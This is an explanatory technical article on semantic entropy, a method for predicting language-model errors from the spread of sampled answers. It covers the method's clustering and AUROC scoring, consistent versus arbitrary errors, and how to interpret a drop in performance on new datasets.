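# How well semantic entropy predicts errors outside its original benchmarks

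## What semantic entropy measures and how its predictions are scored

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a language model's answer varies when the model answers the same question several times. The answers can differ because the model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution. Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers share one meaning and rises as they spread over more meanings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, revised it. Both papers showed that high semantic entropy tends to go with wrong answers on datasets of short questions. The calculation needs no reference answers or training examples, so it is useful for questions that nobody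 has marked yet.

Plain entropy, computed over strings of words, counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as two different outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94. Grouping the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33, which better describes a model that gives Paris as its answer nine times in ten.

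### From sampled answers to a score

To calculate semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1 (temperature controls how random the sampling is). They then sampled an eleventh answer at temperature 0.1, to get one close to the model's most likely output, and marked that answer as right or wrong.

The method then clusters the answers by meaning, using an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another. Two answers go into the same cluster only if each entails the other. The comparison includes the question, because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only when read as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" The algorithm works through the answers in order and compares each new one with the first member of every existing cluster. If none matches, the new answer starts its own cluster. One comparison per cluster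 would be enough with a perfect entailment model, since sameness of meaning is transitive, but the model makes errors, and Kuhn and colleagues note that the clusters can then depend on the order of the comparisons.

The third step adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, and the fourth takes the entropy of the result. Write x for the question, s for a sampled answer and C_i for a cluster:

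$$P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_j \sum_{s \in C_j} p(s \mid x)}, \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\ln P(C_i \mid x)$$

Longer answers have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens. To offset this, Farquhar and colleagues use the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities as p(s | x), though they concede that this correction has little theoretical justification.

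Some commercial models do not reveal token probabilities at all. Discrete semantic entropy does without them and takes each cluster's probability to be its share of the sampled answers. If n_i of the M answers fall in cluster i, then

$$DSE(x) = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{M}\,\ln \frac{n_i}{M}$$

Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performed about as well as the standard one. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that it underestimates entropy on small samples, because some meanings the model would occasionally give never appear. A meaning with a 5% chance on each draw is absent from ten draws about 60% of the time.

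The standard estimator changed between 2023 and 2024, which can mislead anyone comparing papers. Kuhn and colleagues averaged the clusters' negative log-probabilities with equal weight, while the later formula weights each cluster by its probability. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the blog post that accompanied the *Nature* paper, OATML (the authors' research group at Oxford) credits the change with much better results and mentions tokenizer bugs that had made the 2023 figures worse than they should have been.

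For a worked case, take a question from the *Nature* paper, "When was BSkyB's digital service launched?" Suppose that ten samples contain six answers of 1998, three of 1999 and one of 2000. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The maximum for ten samples is ln 10 = 2.30, when no two answers agree. Other studies use other scales. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) takes logarithms to base 2, so that five samples have a maximum of 2.32 bits, confusingly close to the figure for ten samples in nats. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, divide by the logarithm of the number of samples, which puts every score between 0 and 1. On their scale the BSkyB example comes to 0.39.

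### When the clusters are wrong

Suppose that four of the six answers of 1998 give the full date, 1 October 1998, and the other two give only the year. The date entails the year, but the year does not entail the date, so a strict entailment model splits the cluster. The shares become 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and the score rises from 0.90 to 1.28, although the answers still give the same years. Splitting a cluster always adds its share multiplied by the entropy of the split (here 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.38), so a split in the same proportions raises the score most when it divides the model's most frequent answer. When Farquhar and colleagues tested the BSkyB question, their clustering separated the date from the year, and the score flagged a correct answer.

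Clustering can also wrongly merge answers that differ in meaning, which lowers the entropy score and can hide a real disagreement. OATML describes a case in which the system merged "brain" with "central nervous system", although the question asked what encephalitis inflames.

How often such mistakes occur depends a good deal on the answers. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand for each of two datasets and found that the entailment step was right about 93% of the time on one and 95% on the other. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs merged by a small entailment model and found 8% clearly wrong. Answers of unequal length are harder to compare. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested entailment models on 1,000 pairs of correct answers, such as "It is Paris." and a wordy full sentence with the same meaning, and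 the mean similarity was only 0.29. In an extreme case, several of Pishehvar and colleagues' samples correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital but added invented details, and because the short answers did not entail those details, the score came out at its maximum. They fixed this by extracting the bare final answer before clustering.

For some questions, there is no single correct way to cluster the answers. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, makes this point about open-ended answers in general, and its own instructions to the clustering model are an example. The model must group answers that recommend the same class of drug and separate answers that recommend different drugs, so the instructions conflict when two answers recommend different drugs from the same class.

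### Scoring the predictions

Testing whether semantic entropy predicts errors requires labeling each answer right or wrong. Kuhn and colleagues labeled answers by their word overlap with a reference answer. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether the model's answer meant the same as the reference.

The usual summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. (Kuhn and colleagues' definition has "correct" and "incorrect" the wrong way round, evidently a slip.) Five invented questions, with ten samples each, are enough to see how it works:

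| Question | Cluster sizes | Semantic entropy (nats) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | wrong |
| B | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | correct |
| C | 9, 1 | 0.33 | wrong |
| D | 10 | 0 | correct |
| E | 10 | 0 | correct |

The two wrong answers (A and C) and three correct ones (B, D and E) make six pairs of one wrong and one correct answer. A ranks above all three correct answers, and C ranks above D and E but not B, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. If the clustering splits B's largest group into 4 and 2, as with the BSkyB dates, B rises to 1.28 and ties with A. The AUROC then falls to 0.75, though the model's answers have not changed.

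Hoche and colleagues measured the size of this effect on real data. They replaced the entailment model with an encoder trained to recognise when two answers state the same fact, and kept the sampled answers and entropy formula unchanged. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, the mean AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73. They trained the encoder on pairs sorted by correctness, so some of the gain may come from features that correlate with correct answers rather than from more accurate comparison of meaning. However, they took the training questions from a dataset they excluded from the tests, and they report that the encoder also groups identical wrong answers together.

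AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged. A high AUROC does not give a user a threshold for distrusting an answer. Rejection accuracy, which is closer to practice, is the model's accuracy on the questions that remain after a system declines those with the highest semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues summarise it over all cut-offs as a single area, AURAC, which is more sensitive than AUROC to the model's accuracy before any questions are declined.

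### Confabulations and consistent errors

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect one kind of mistake, confabulation, which they define as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, so that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) instead defines a confabulation as an error for which no tested variant of the question gets a correct answer, whether or not the wrong answer changes.

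A consistent error is a wrong answer that the model gives repeatedly. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts an error as self-consistent only if the model's most likely answer and fifteen samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same wrong meaning. A single sample with a different meaning is enough to stop an error from counting as self-consistent, even though the fifteen samples then have a semantic entropy of only 0.24 nats. Errors range from fully stable to fully scattered, and any line between consistent and other errors depends on how many samples one draws and how randomly.

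Consistent errors can lower AUROC because they get the lowest possible semantic entropy score. Suppose the table had a sixth question, F, with ten identical wrong answers. Its score would be 0, so it could tie with a correct answer but never rank above one. F would tie with D and E and rank below B, and AUROC for the whole set would fall from 0.83 to 0.67. If F were the only error, AUROC would be 0.33, which is worse than guessing. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice, with AUROCs for semantic entropy between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on the rest.

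Sebastian Farquhar, one of the method's inventors, acknowledged this limit in the University of Oxford's press release for the *Nature* paper, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." OATML's list of what the method will miss includes false facts and bad reasoning habits picked up in training, deliberate deception, and cases where a model's training does not apply to a new setting. The last exclusion is especially important for use on new subjects, where a model may well fail in this way. According to the *Nature* abstract, the method "robustly generalizes to new tasks not seen before", which can be consistent with these exclusions if the claim covers only confabulations.

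Farquhar and colleagues, however, scored semantic entropy against all wrong answers, not just confabulations, which are arbitrary errors. They describe the results as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. AUROC over all errors is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is. If semantic entropy reaches 0.90 on arbitrary errors and 0.45 on consistent ones, its overall AUROC is 0.79 on a dataset where three quarters of the errors are arbitrary and 0.63 on one where only 40% are.

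### Predicting errors and measuring uncertainty

All of this concerns prediction, meaning that wrong answers tend to have higher scores than correct ones on some set of questions. A broader claim, the uncertainty interpretation, is often made as well: semantic entropy measures how uncertain the model is, whatever the task. Farquhar and colleagues adopt this interpretation when they write that a low score "shows that the LLM is confident about the meaning", and they take their results as a sign that models are better at knowing what they don't know than earlier work had argued.

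A score can predict errors for reasons that have little to do with uncertainty. Pishehvar and colleagues tested discrete semantic entropy on made-up arithmetic problems and got AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs. They then ranked the same problems by the number of digits and operations, which requires no language model, and got 0.84 and 0.83. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, semantic entropy reached 0.87, while a difficulty measure based on the length of the reference solution reached only 0.65, so there the samples provided information beyond that measure of difficulty. The similar scores on arithmetic don't refute the uncertainty interpretation, since a model might be less certain about longer sums, but they show that an AUROC of 0.83 alone is weak evidence for it.

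A model can also give the same wrong answer consistently, which produces low entropy. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a figure of 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, and concludes that semantic entropy detects uncertainty, not incorrectness. On that reading, the measure worked as intended and the models were confident in false answers. *Semantic Energy* (2025) criticizes the measure itself. Because five identical wrong answers give a score of zero, it argues that entropy reflects only the randomness of generation and misses uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues, by contrast, describe the errors they detect as those caused by a lack of knowledge. The dispute is partly about what "lack of knowledge" means, because a model that has learned a falsehood lacks knowledge but shows no doubt.

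Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, raise a more basic objection. They distinguish measuring a model's confidence from extracting a number that helps predict errors. They reason that if a model has degrees of confidence, these must lie in its weights, yet the spread of its answers also depends on settings that the user picks. A user can make almost any model look confident by restricting sampling to the most likely tokens. Keeling and Street suggest that sampling at temperature 1 without this restriction would avoid the distortion, but they find no positive account of why the spread of answers should then match the model's confidence. Neither founding paper uses exactly those settings. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 but cut off the less likely tokens, and Kuhn and colleagues favoured a temperature of 0.5 because it gave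 the highest AUROC. That result supports using 0.5 to predict errors, but it gives no reason to think that the spread of answers at 0.5 is the model's confidence.

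## What a failure outside the original benchmarks could show

If semantic entropy measures how uncertain a model is, whatever the task, it ought to predict errors on new tasks about as well as on the old ones. Farquhar and colleagues encourage that expectation when they write that the method needs no task-specific data. Suppose, then, that someone tries it on new questions and the AUROC drops to nearly 0.5. A critic could argue as follows:

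1. A measure of general uncertainty predicts errors wherever a model makes them.
2. Semantic entropy does not predict errors outside its original benchmarks.
3. Therefore semantic entropy does not measure general uncertainty. It did well at first because it tracked benchmark-specific correlates, meaning features such as question type or answer length that go with errors on those datasets but not in general.

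The failure alone is not enough evidence for the correlates. The critic can strengthen the argument by showing that such features alone can produce a good AUROC, and that the AUROC falls without them. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) offer evidence of both in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. They took questions that the language model Llama 3 8B had answered and passed them through a separate text encoder, which has only 22.7 million parameters and so presumably knows few of the answers. A classifier trained on the encoder's output predicted Llama's errors with AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets, without any information from Llama itself. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, which is within that range.

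Seo and colleagues also tested probes, which are classifiers that predict errors from the model's internal activations. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, removing the two-choice questions cut a probe's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.73. On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.70 when the training and test questions came from different subjects.

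The strongest form of the argument is an inference to the best explanation. If semantic entropy predicted errors in the original benchmarks only because it tracked things that correlated with errors there, that would explain both its early success and its later failure. A defender of semantic entropy would need a separate explanation for each new dataset.

Unlike these predictors, semantic entropy is not trained on correctness labels, so it cannot learn a shortcut from them, but the way the score is calculated can still introduce one. Ten answers to a yes-no question form at most two clusters, ignoring hedged answers, so the score cannot exceed ln 2 = 0.69 nats. Ten answers to an open question can all differ in meaning, so the score can reach ln 10 = 2.30 nats. If the yes-no questions are also easier, semantic entropy will predict errors partly because it reflects question type.

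### What the argument takes for granted

The first step assumes that models are uncertain when they are wrong. According to *Semantic Energy*, entropy represents uncertainty accurately only if the training data match the real distribution of responses and the model has fitted those data without bias. A model that has learned a common misconception can repeat it in every sample. A model can also be uncertain without being wrong. If asked to name a city in France, it might give ten different cities, all correct. Farquhar and colleagues say that they do not separate uncertainty caused by limited information from uncertainty in the data themselves, so even a perfect estimate of the entropy would mix the two.

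The second step assumes that the experiment measured what it was meant to measure. The samples have to reflect the model's range of answers, the clusters have to match the answers' meanings, and the correctness labels have to be right. The AUROCs from the old and new data also have to be comparable, which depends on what each dataset contains.

The critic's conclusion also omits a possibility between general uncertainty and benchmark correlates. Semantic entropy could measure how arbitrary a model's answers are on every dataset, while arbitrary answers cause most of the errors on some datasets and few on others. Farquhar and colleagues claim something close to this when they restrict their target to confabulations. In that case, the critic's argument would refute the broad uncertainty interpretation but not the narrower claim.

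### Distribution shift without training

A trained error detector can fail under distribution shift because a pattern it learned from one set of questions does not hold on another. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in a classifier trained on the model's final hidden state, which did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than its test questions. Semantic entropy uses no such classifier, and they give this as a reason to expect it to be more robust.

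Farquhar and colleagues still chose parts of the method by looking at data. They settled on ten samples after analyzing the options, and picked GPT-3.5 as the entailment model because its judgments agreed well with human raters and led to good detection. For biographies they switched to DeBERTa, a much smaller model, because it gave a higher AUROC on the training examples. They also loosened the clustering rule, so that entailment in one direction was enough if neither answer contradicted the other. Because GPT-4 often declined to answer, they added a rule that sets the score to its maximum when more than half the answers contain phrases such as "not available". Anyone who uses semantic entropy to reject answers must also choose a threshold, and one that works for ten short answers may not work in other settings.

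The entailment model can also face a distribution shift. Its developers trained DeBERTa to judge entailment on a general collection of sentence pairs, and drug regimens or legal holdings may look quite different from those pairs. The entailment model may therefore handle such text badly, even if the semantic entropy calculation stays the same.

*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which the questions can also shift. The proportions of different tasks may change while the scores and labels within each task behave as before, or the scores and labels within a task may behave differently. Both can lower the overall AUROC, but only the second means that semantic entropy has become worse at ranking answers to a given kind of question.

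### Rival explanations and their predictions

At least five things could lower the AUROC on new data, and they lead to different expectations about what would happen next.

| Explanation | Why AUROC falls | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-specific correlates | The new questions lack the feature that went with errors | AUROC is near 0.5 among questions that share the feature, even on the original benchmarks |
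| A different mix of errors | More of the errors are consistent | AUROC stays high on arbitrary errors, and other scores based on the model's output fall too |
| Bad clustering | Answers with one meaning split, or answers with different meanings merge | A better entailment model raises AUROC on the same samples |
| Bad labels | Some verdicts of right or wrong are mistaken | Better labels raise AUROC with the same scores |
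| Poor sampling settings | Most scores bunch together, often at zero | Another temperature or a larger sample budget raises AUROC on the same questions |

In the extreme case of the last explanation, the temperature is so close to zero that the model gives the same answer every time. Every question then has a semantic entropy of zero, so every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. This would happen on any dataset, including the original ones, regardless of what the model had learned.

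Bad labels can do a surprising amount of damage. Suppose that a share a of the answers labelled wrong are really correct, that a share b of those labelled correct are really wrong, and that these mistakes have nothing to do with the scores. Then

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (1 - a - b)\,(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5).$$

If a quarter of the labels in each class are wrong, and the mistakes don't depend on the score, a true AUROC of 0.79 will be measured as 0.645. Mistakes that do depend on the score, for instance because longer answers have higher entropy and are marked more harshly, can raise or lower the measured AUROC. Movahhedrad and colleagues showed how much labels matter by reanalysing 11,019 saved answers from one language model to questions from four tasks, including CoQA, a conversational dataset on which the original label required an exact match with the reference string. For one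 mix of tasks, a score called Mahalanobis distance beat token entropy by 0.12 in AUROC under the original labels. With more suitable marking rules for each task, token entropy led by 0.22, although neither method's scores had changed.

*The Confidence Manifold* gives some support to the mix-of-errors explanation. Semantic entropy, token entropy and the model's own estimate that an answer is true all did badly on TruthfulQA's misconception questions, scoring between 0.44 and 0.64. Bad clustering could not have caused the last two to fail, since neither uses clusters.

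### Why one failure does not settle the matter

The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the classic account of this predicament in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. To derive a prediction from a hypothesis, a physicist also needs many auxiliary assumptions, including some about how the instruments work. When the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the experiment does not show which. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge.

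When a prediction fails, it is sometimes right to blame an auxiliary assumption rather than the theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts, astronomers who found Uranus off its predicted path kept Newton's theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit. Similarly, if semantic entropy fails to predict errors, bad clustering could be the cause, or the idea behind the method could be wrong.

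Quine thought that people usually respond to such conflicts by making the fewest changes to their least central beliefs. Someone who trusts semantic entropy will therefore tend to suspect the entailment model or the labels first. It's sensible to check those first, but that isn't evidence that they are at fault. Some responses are still better than others. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that writers move from the modest claim that a failed prediction leaves several revisions open to the much stronger claim that evidence can do little to choose among them. Only the modest claim is needed here, and more experiments can rule out some of the revisions.

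Psychologists met the same problem with tests of traits such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, distinguish a test's power to predict some outcome from the claim that it measures a construct, meaning an attribute that people are assumed to have and to show in their test scores. In their example, a measure X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told that they have failed an exam. Psychologists can use that correlation without a theory, but to claim that X measures proneness to anxiety, they need further studies to rule out other interpretations, such as academic ambition. Similarly, an AUROC of 0.79 on trivia questions shows that semantic entropy predicts errors on those questions, but the claim that it measures uncertainty needs further studies to rule out other interpretations.

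Cronbach and Meehl list three ways to read a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory linking the construct to the outcome is wrong, or the experiment was a poor test of the hypothesis. For semantic entropy, the theory is that models are uncertain when they are wrong, so a dataset full of confident errors counts first against the theory. Bad labels make the experiment a poor test. Bad clustering could count as a fault in either the test or the experiment, because the entailment model is part of the measure but can be replaced.

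Cronbach and Meehl hold that a test's defenders cannot keep claiming that it reflects a construct if negative results recur. They set a stricter standard for users than for researchers: if a proper investigation of a published test comes out negative, people should stop using it until someone has reconciled the test with the construct. If semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.55 on a hospital's questions, the hospital has good reason not to rely on it for those questions, whichever explanation is correct.

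### How the mix of errors changes AUROC

To see why the overall AUROC is a weighted average over kinds of error, let w_k be the share of wrong answers that belong to kind k, and let A_k be the AUROC for that kind alone. Picking a wrong answer at random amounts to picking a kind with probability w_k and then an answer of that kind, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_k w_k A_k.$$

Suppose semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.9 on confabulations and 0.5 on consistent errors. On a dataset where 72.5% of the errors are confabulations, the overall figure is 0.725 × 0.9 + 0.275 × 0.5 = 0.79, the same as the average in the *Nature* paper. On a dataset where only 25% are confabulations, it is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.60. A critic who saw only the overall figures would conclude that semantic entropy works much worse on the second dataset, even though it detects each kind of error as well there as on the first.

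The value of 0.5 for consistent errors is the highest possible. When all the samples agree on an error, it scores zero and can at best tie with a correct answer, so the AUROC for these errors is half the share of correct answers that also score zero. If that share is 60%, the AUROC for consistent errors is 0.30, and the overall figure with 25% confabulations falls to 0.45, which is worse than guessing.

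Changing a model's instructions may be enough to change the mix of errors it makes. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* looked at errors where the model was wrong under every rephrasing, even if its wrong answer changed, and never expressed doubt. These made up 36% of errors under ordinary instructions but 4% when some of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", because the model then admitted uncertainty in most of these cases. The paper recommends reporting results separately for each kind of error, since a single total hides such differences.

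### How question type alone can produce a high AUROC

The opposite case is a good AUROC that owes nothing to the model's uncertainty about particular questions. Imagine 50 yes-no questions, of which the model gets 90% right, and 50 open questions, of which it gets 30% right. Mixed sets like this occur in practice, since BioASQ, the biomedical dataset in the original tests, includes yes-no questions. There are 45 correct and 5 wrong answers to the yes-no questions, and 15 correct and 35 wrong answers to the open ones. Now take a score that depends only on question type, with 1 for every open question and 0 for every yes-no question. The 40 wrong and 60 correct answers make 2,400 pairs:

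| Wrong answer to | Correct answer to | Pairs | Credit per pair | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open question | yes-no question | 35 × 45 = 1,575 | 1 | 1,575 |
| open question | open question | 35 × 15 = 525 | 0.5 | 262.5 |
| yes-no question | yes-no question | 5 × 45 = 225 | 0.5 | 112.5 |
| yes-no question | open question | 5 × 15 = 75 | 0 | 0 |

The total credit is 1,950, which gives an AUROC of 1,950 / 2,400 = 0.81. Within each question type, every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. On a new dataset of only open questions, the AUROC would drop from 0.81 to 0.5, which is the collapse the critic describes. Changing the mix to 90 yes-no questions and 10 open ones would also lower the AUROC, to 0.70.

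The general formula has two sums, because both the wrong and the correct answer can come from any type. If u_g is type g's share of the wrong answers, v_h is type h's share of the correct ones, and A_gh is the AUROC for wrong answers of type g against correct answers of type h, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_g \sum_h u_g\, v_h\, A_{gh}.$$

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of clinical machine learning, uses this decomposition for two groups of patients and credits the idea behind its cross-group terms to Kallus and Zhou. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) describes the same effect on maps as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the whole disappears or reverses in the parts. In its synthetic example, position along one axis predicts where points lie with an AUROC of 0.67 across the whole region but only about 0.5 within each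 half.

Pooling can also hide a signal. Movahhedrad and colleagues construct a score that ranks wrong answers above correct ones perfectly within every group but has a different overall level in each group. If half the answers in every group are wrong and there are K groups of equal size, the pooled AUROC is 0.5 + 1/(2K), or 0.55 for ten groups. On a broad benchmark, pooling could hide some of semantic entropy's signal in the same way if some subjects simply allow more ways to answer.

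On real data, one uncertainty method beat another within all four tasks in 239 comparisons, but in 66 of these the order reversed for some mix of the tasks. Using ranks to put each method's scores on a common scale across tasks removed all 66 reversals. A drop in a pooled figure could therefore mean that semantic entropy has lost its ability to rank answers within tasks, or only that its scores for different tasks are not on a common scale.

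### Tests that could separate the explanations

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose an illness from its effects on the whole body, not a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and inspect each piece. Researchers studying semantic entropy are partly in the watchmaker's position, because they can save the samples, clusters, scores and labels, then replace one while keeping the others fixed. They cannot examine the model's uncertainty itself this way.

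If semantic entropy tracked only question type, its AUROC should be about 0.5 among open questions alone and among yes-no questions alone. The original benchmarks are enough to check this. The test is demanding, because a model may really be less certain about open questions, and comparing only within types removes that difference as well as any effect of question type alone.

The choice of question types also matters. After Seo and colleagues removed two-choice questions from Mintaka, another factual dataset, and separated its subjects, their question-only classifier still had an AUROC of 0.62, so some unknown shortcut probably remained. Such a classifier is a useful baseline to run alongside semantic entropy. On HotpotQA without two-choice questions, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.55, while the probe's was still 0.73. The shortcut had inflated the probe's result but did not fully explain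 it.

To test whether clustering caused the failure, investigators should run a new entailment model on the old samples, much as Hoche and colleagues did with their encoder. If this restores the original performance, correlates are no longer needed to explain the fall. Investigators can also change the labels while holding the scores fixed, or change the sampling settings while holding the questions fixed. Because they might try repairs until one succeeds, they should check that a better entailment model also works on questions they didn't use to choose it. Cronbach and Meehl similarly require fresh data after any change in how a test is scored.

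Calculating AUROC separately for confabulations and consistent errors would test the mix-of-errors explanation. But the test would be circular if "consistent" meant that the ten samples agreed and the same ten samples were used to calculate semantic entropy. Semantic entropy would be bound to look good on the other errors, and a defender could excuse every missed error by calling it consistent. It would be better to classify the errors with a separate set of samples, use the weighted average of the two AUROCs to predict the overall AUROC, and compare the prediction with the result. Cronbach and Meehl similarly require that a theory rescued by splitting a concept, such as anxiety into several types, be tested on new data.

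All the tests so far leave the model as it is. A more direct test would change the model's information about a question and check whether semantic entropy changes too. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages that come with some of their questions because the models made too few mistakes when they could see them. Supplying the passage for a randomly chosen half of the questions would give the model the missing fact without changing the question type or subject. Semantic entropy should fall on those questions if it measures uncertainty, and stay the same if it reflects only features of the questions. The passages should not shorten or simplify the answers, though, because the answers' form could then cause a change in semantic entropy.

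Giving the model a false passage would make the test stronger. A model that relies on the passage should give the same wrong answer each time, so semantic entropy should fall while errors become more common. This would look like a failure in an AUROC table, even though the score would have changed as the uncertainty interpretation predicts. Cronbach and Meehl describe experiments of this sort, in which researchers induce a state and check whether the test detects it.

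They also warn about influences that change a test score without changing the attribute the test is meant to measure, such as coaching that improves test-taking but not schoolwork. Temperature is a clear candidate because, as Keeling and Street note, it changes the spread of answers but not the model's weights.

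## The original tests on question-answering datasets

The two original papers tested semantic entropy on six datasets of short questions. Kuhn and colleagues used two, and Farquhar and colleagues used five. Both used TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. Later researchers compare their results with those from the two papers.

### The 2023 tests

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of open models from Meta, in four sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. The models answered 8,000 TriviaQA questions from memory and about 8,000 questions from the conversational dataset CoQA with a supporting passage. The largest model got 50.6% right on TriviaQA and 82.3% on CoQA, and semantic entropy predicted its errors with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.77. The AUROC rose with model size.

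Semantic entropy did only slightly better than length-adjusted entropy over strings, which reached 0.80 and 0.75. P(True), a method from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), did much worse. It shows the model several of its own answers, asks whether one of them is true, and uses the probability of the reply "True" as the confidence score. Kuhn and colleagues may have underestimated it, because they gave OPT ten worked examples, while the original work used twenty and a 52-billion-parameter model.

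The number of clusters among ten samples, a cruder score than semantic entropy, had much of the same predictive power. On TriviaQA, questions the model got wrong had 3.89 clusters on average, compared with 1.89 for those it got right, and the count alone had an AUROC of 0.79. On CoQA, the averages were only 1.77 and 1.27, and the AUROC was 0.66.

Kuhn and colleagues also varied the rule for marking answers correct. This hardly changed the AUROC on TriviaQA, but requiring an exact match with the reference answer lowered it from 0.77 to 0.67 on CoQA. They consider that rule too strict for CoQA because its answers are so varied.

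### The 2024 tests

The *Nature* study covered more subjects and newer models. Besides TriviaQA, Farquhar and colleagues used SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google queries) and SVAMP (elementary-school arithmetic word problems). They tested six models on 400 questions from each of the five datasets: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. This gave 30 combinations of model and dataset, and 12,000 scored answers to 2,000 questions.

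The prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", and the answers averaged 96 characters, with a standard deviation of 70. GPT-4 marked them, a way of labeling that other researchers have since questioned. Averaged over the 30 combinations, the AUROCs were:

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Plain entropy | 0.691 |
| Supervised classifier | 0.687 |

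Semantic entropy's lead over plain entropy had grown from 0.03 or less to 0.10. Longer answers are one likely reason. A fact can be worded in many more ways in a full sentence than in a two-word phrase, so entropy over strings picks up more variation unrelated to meaning. But Farquhar and colleagues had also changed the estimator, fixed the tokenizer bugs and moved to better models, and comparing the two papers cannot separate these causes.

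### How much the datasets differed

For each model, the average over datasets lay between 0.78 and 0.81. Farquhar and colleagues call this performance stable, which is true across models. But each figure averages all five datasets, so it could hide large differences between them. They report the individual results in the supplement rather than the main paper. They give no standard errors for the averages in the main paper because, they argue, the spread depends more on the chosen models and datasets than on the method.

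A later replication gives an idea of the spread. Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, ran the same five datasets with ten samples at temperature 1, but asked for answers "as briefly as possible" and clustered them with DeBERTa. Their AUROCs for two of the models, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04, were:

| Dataset | Falcon 7B Instruct, semantic entropy | Falcon 7B Instruct, plain entropy | Llama 2 7B, semantic entropy | Llama 2 7B, plain entropy |
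|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.791 | 0.750 | 0.784 | 0.751 |
| SQuAD | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.785 | 0.757 |
| NQ-Open | 0.716 | 0.671 | 0.775 | 0.750 |
| SVAMP | 0.698 | 0.732 | 0.878 | 0.841 |
| BioASQ | 0.831 | 0.655 | 0.852 | 0.819 |
| Mean | 0.740 | 0.695 | 0.815 | 0.784 |

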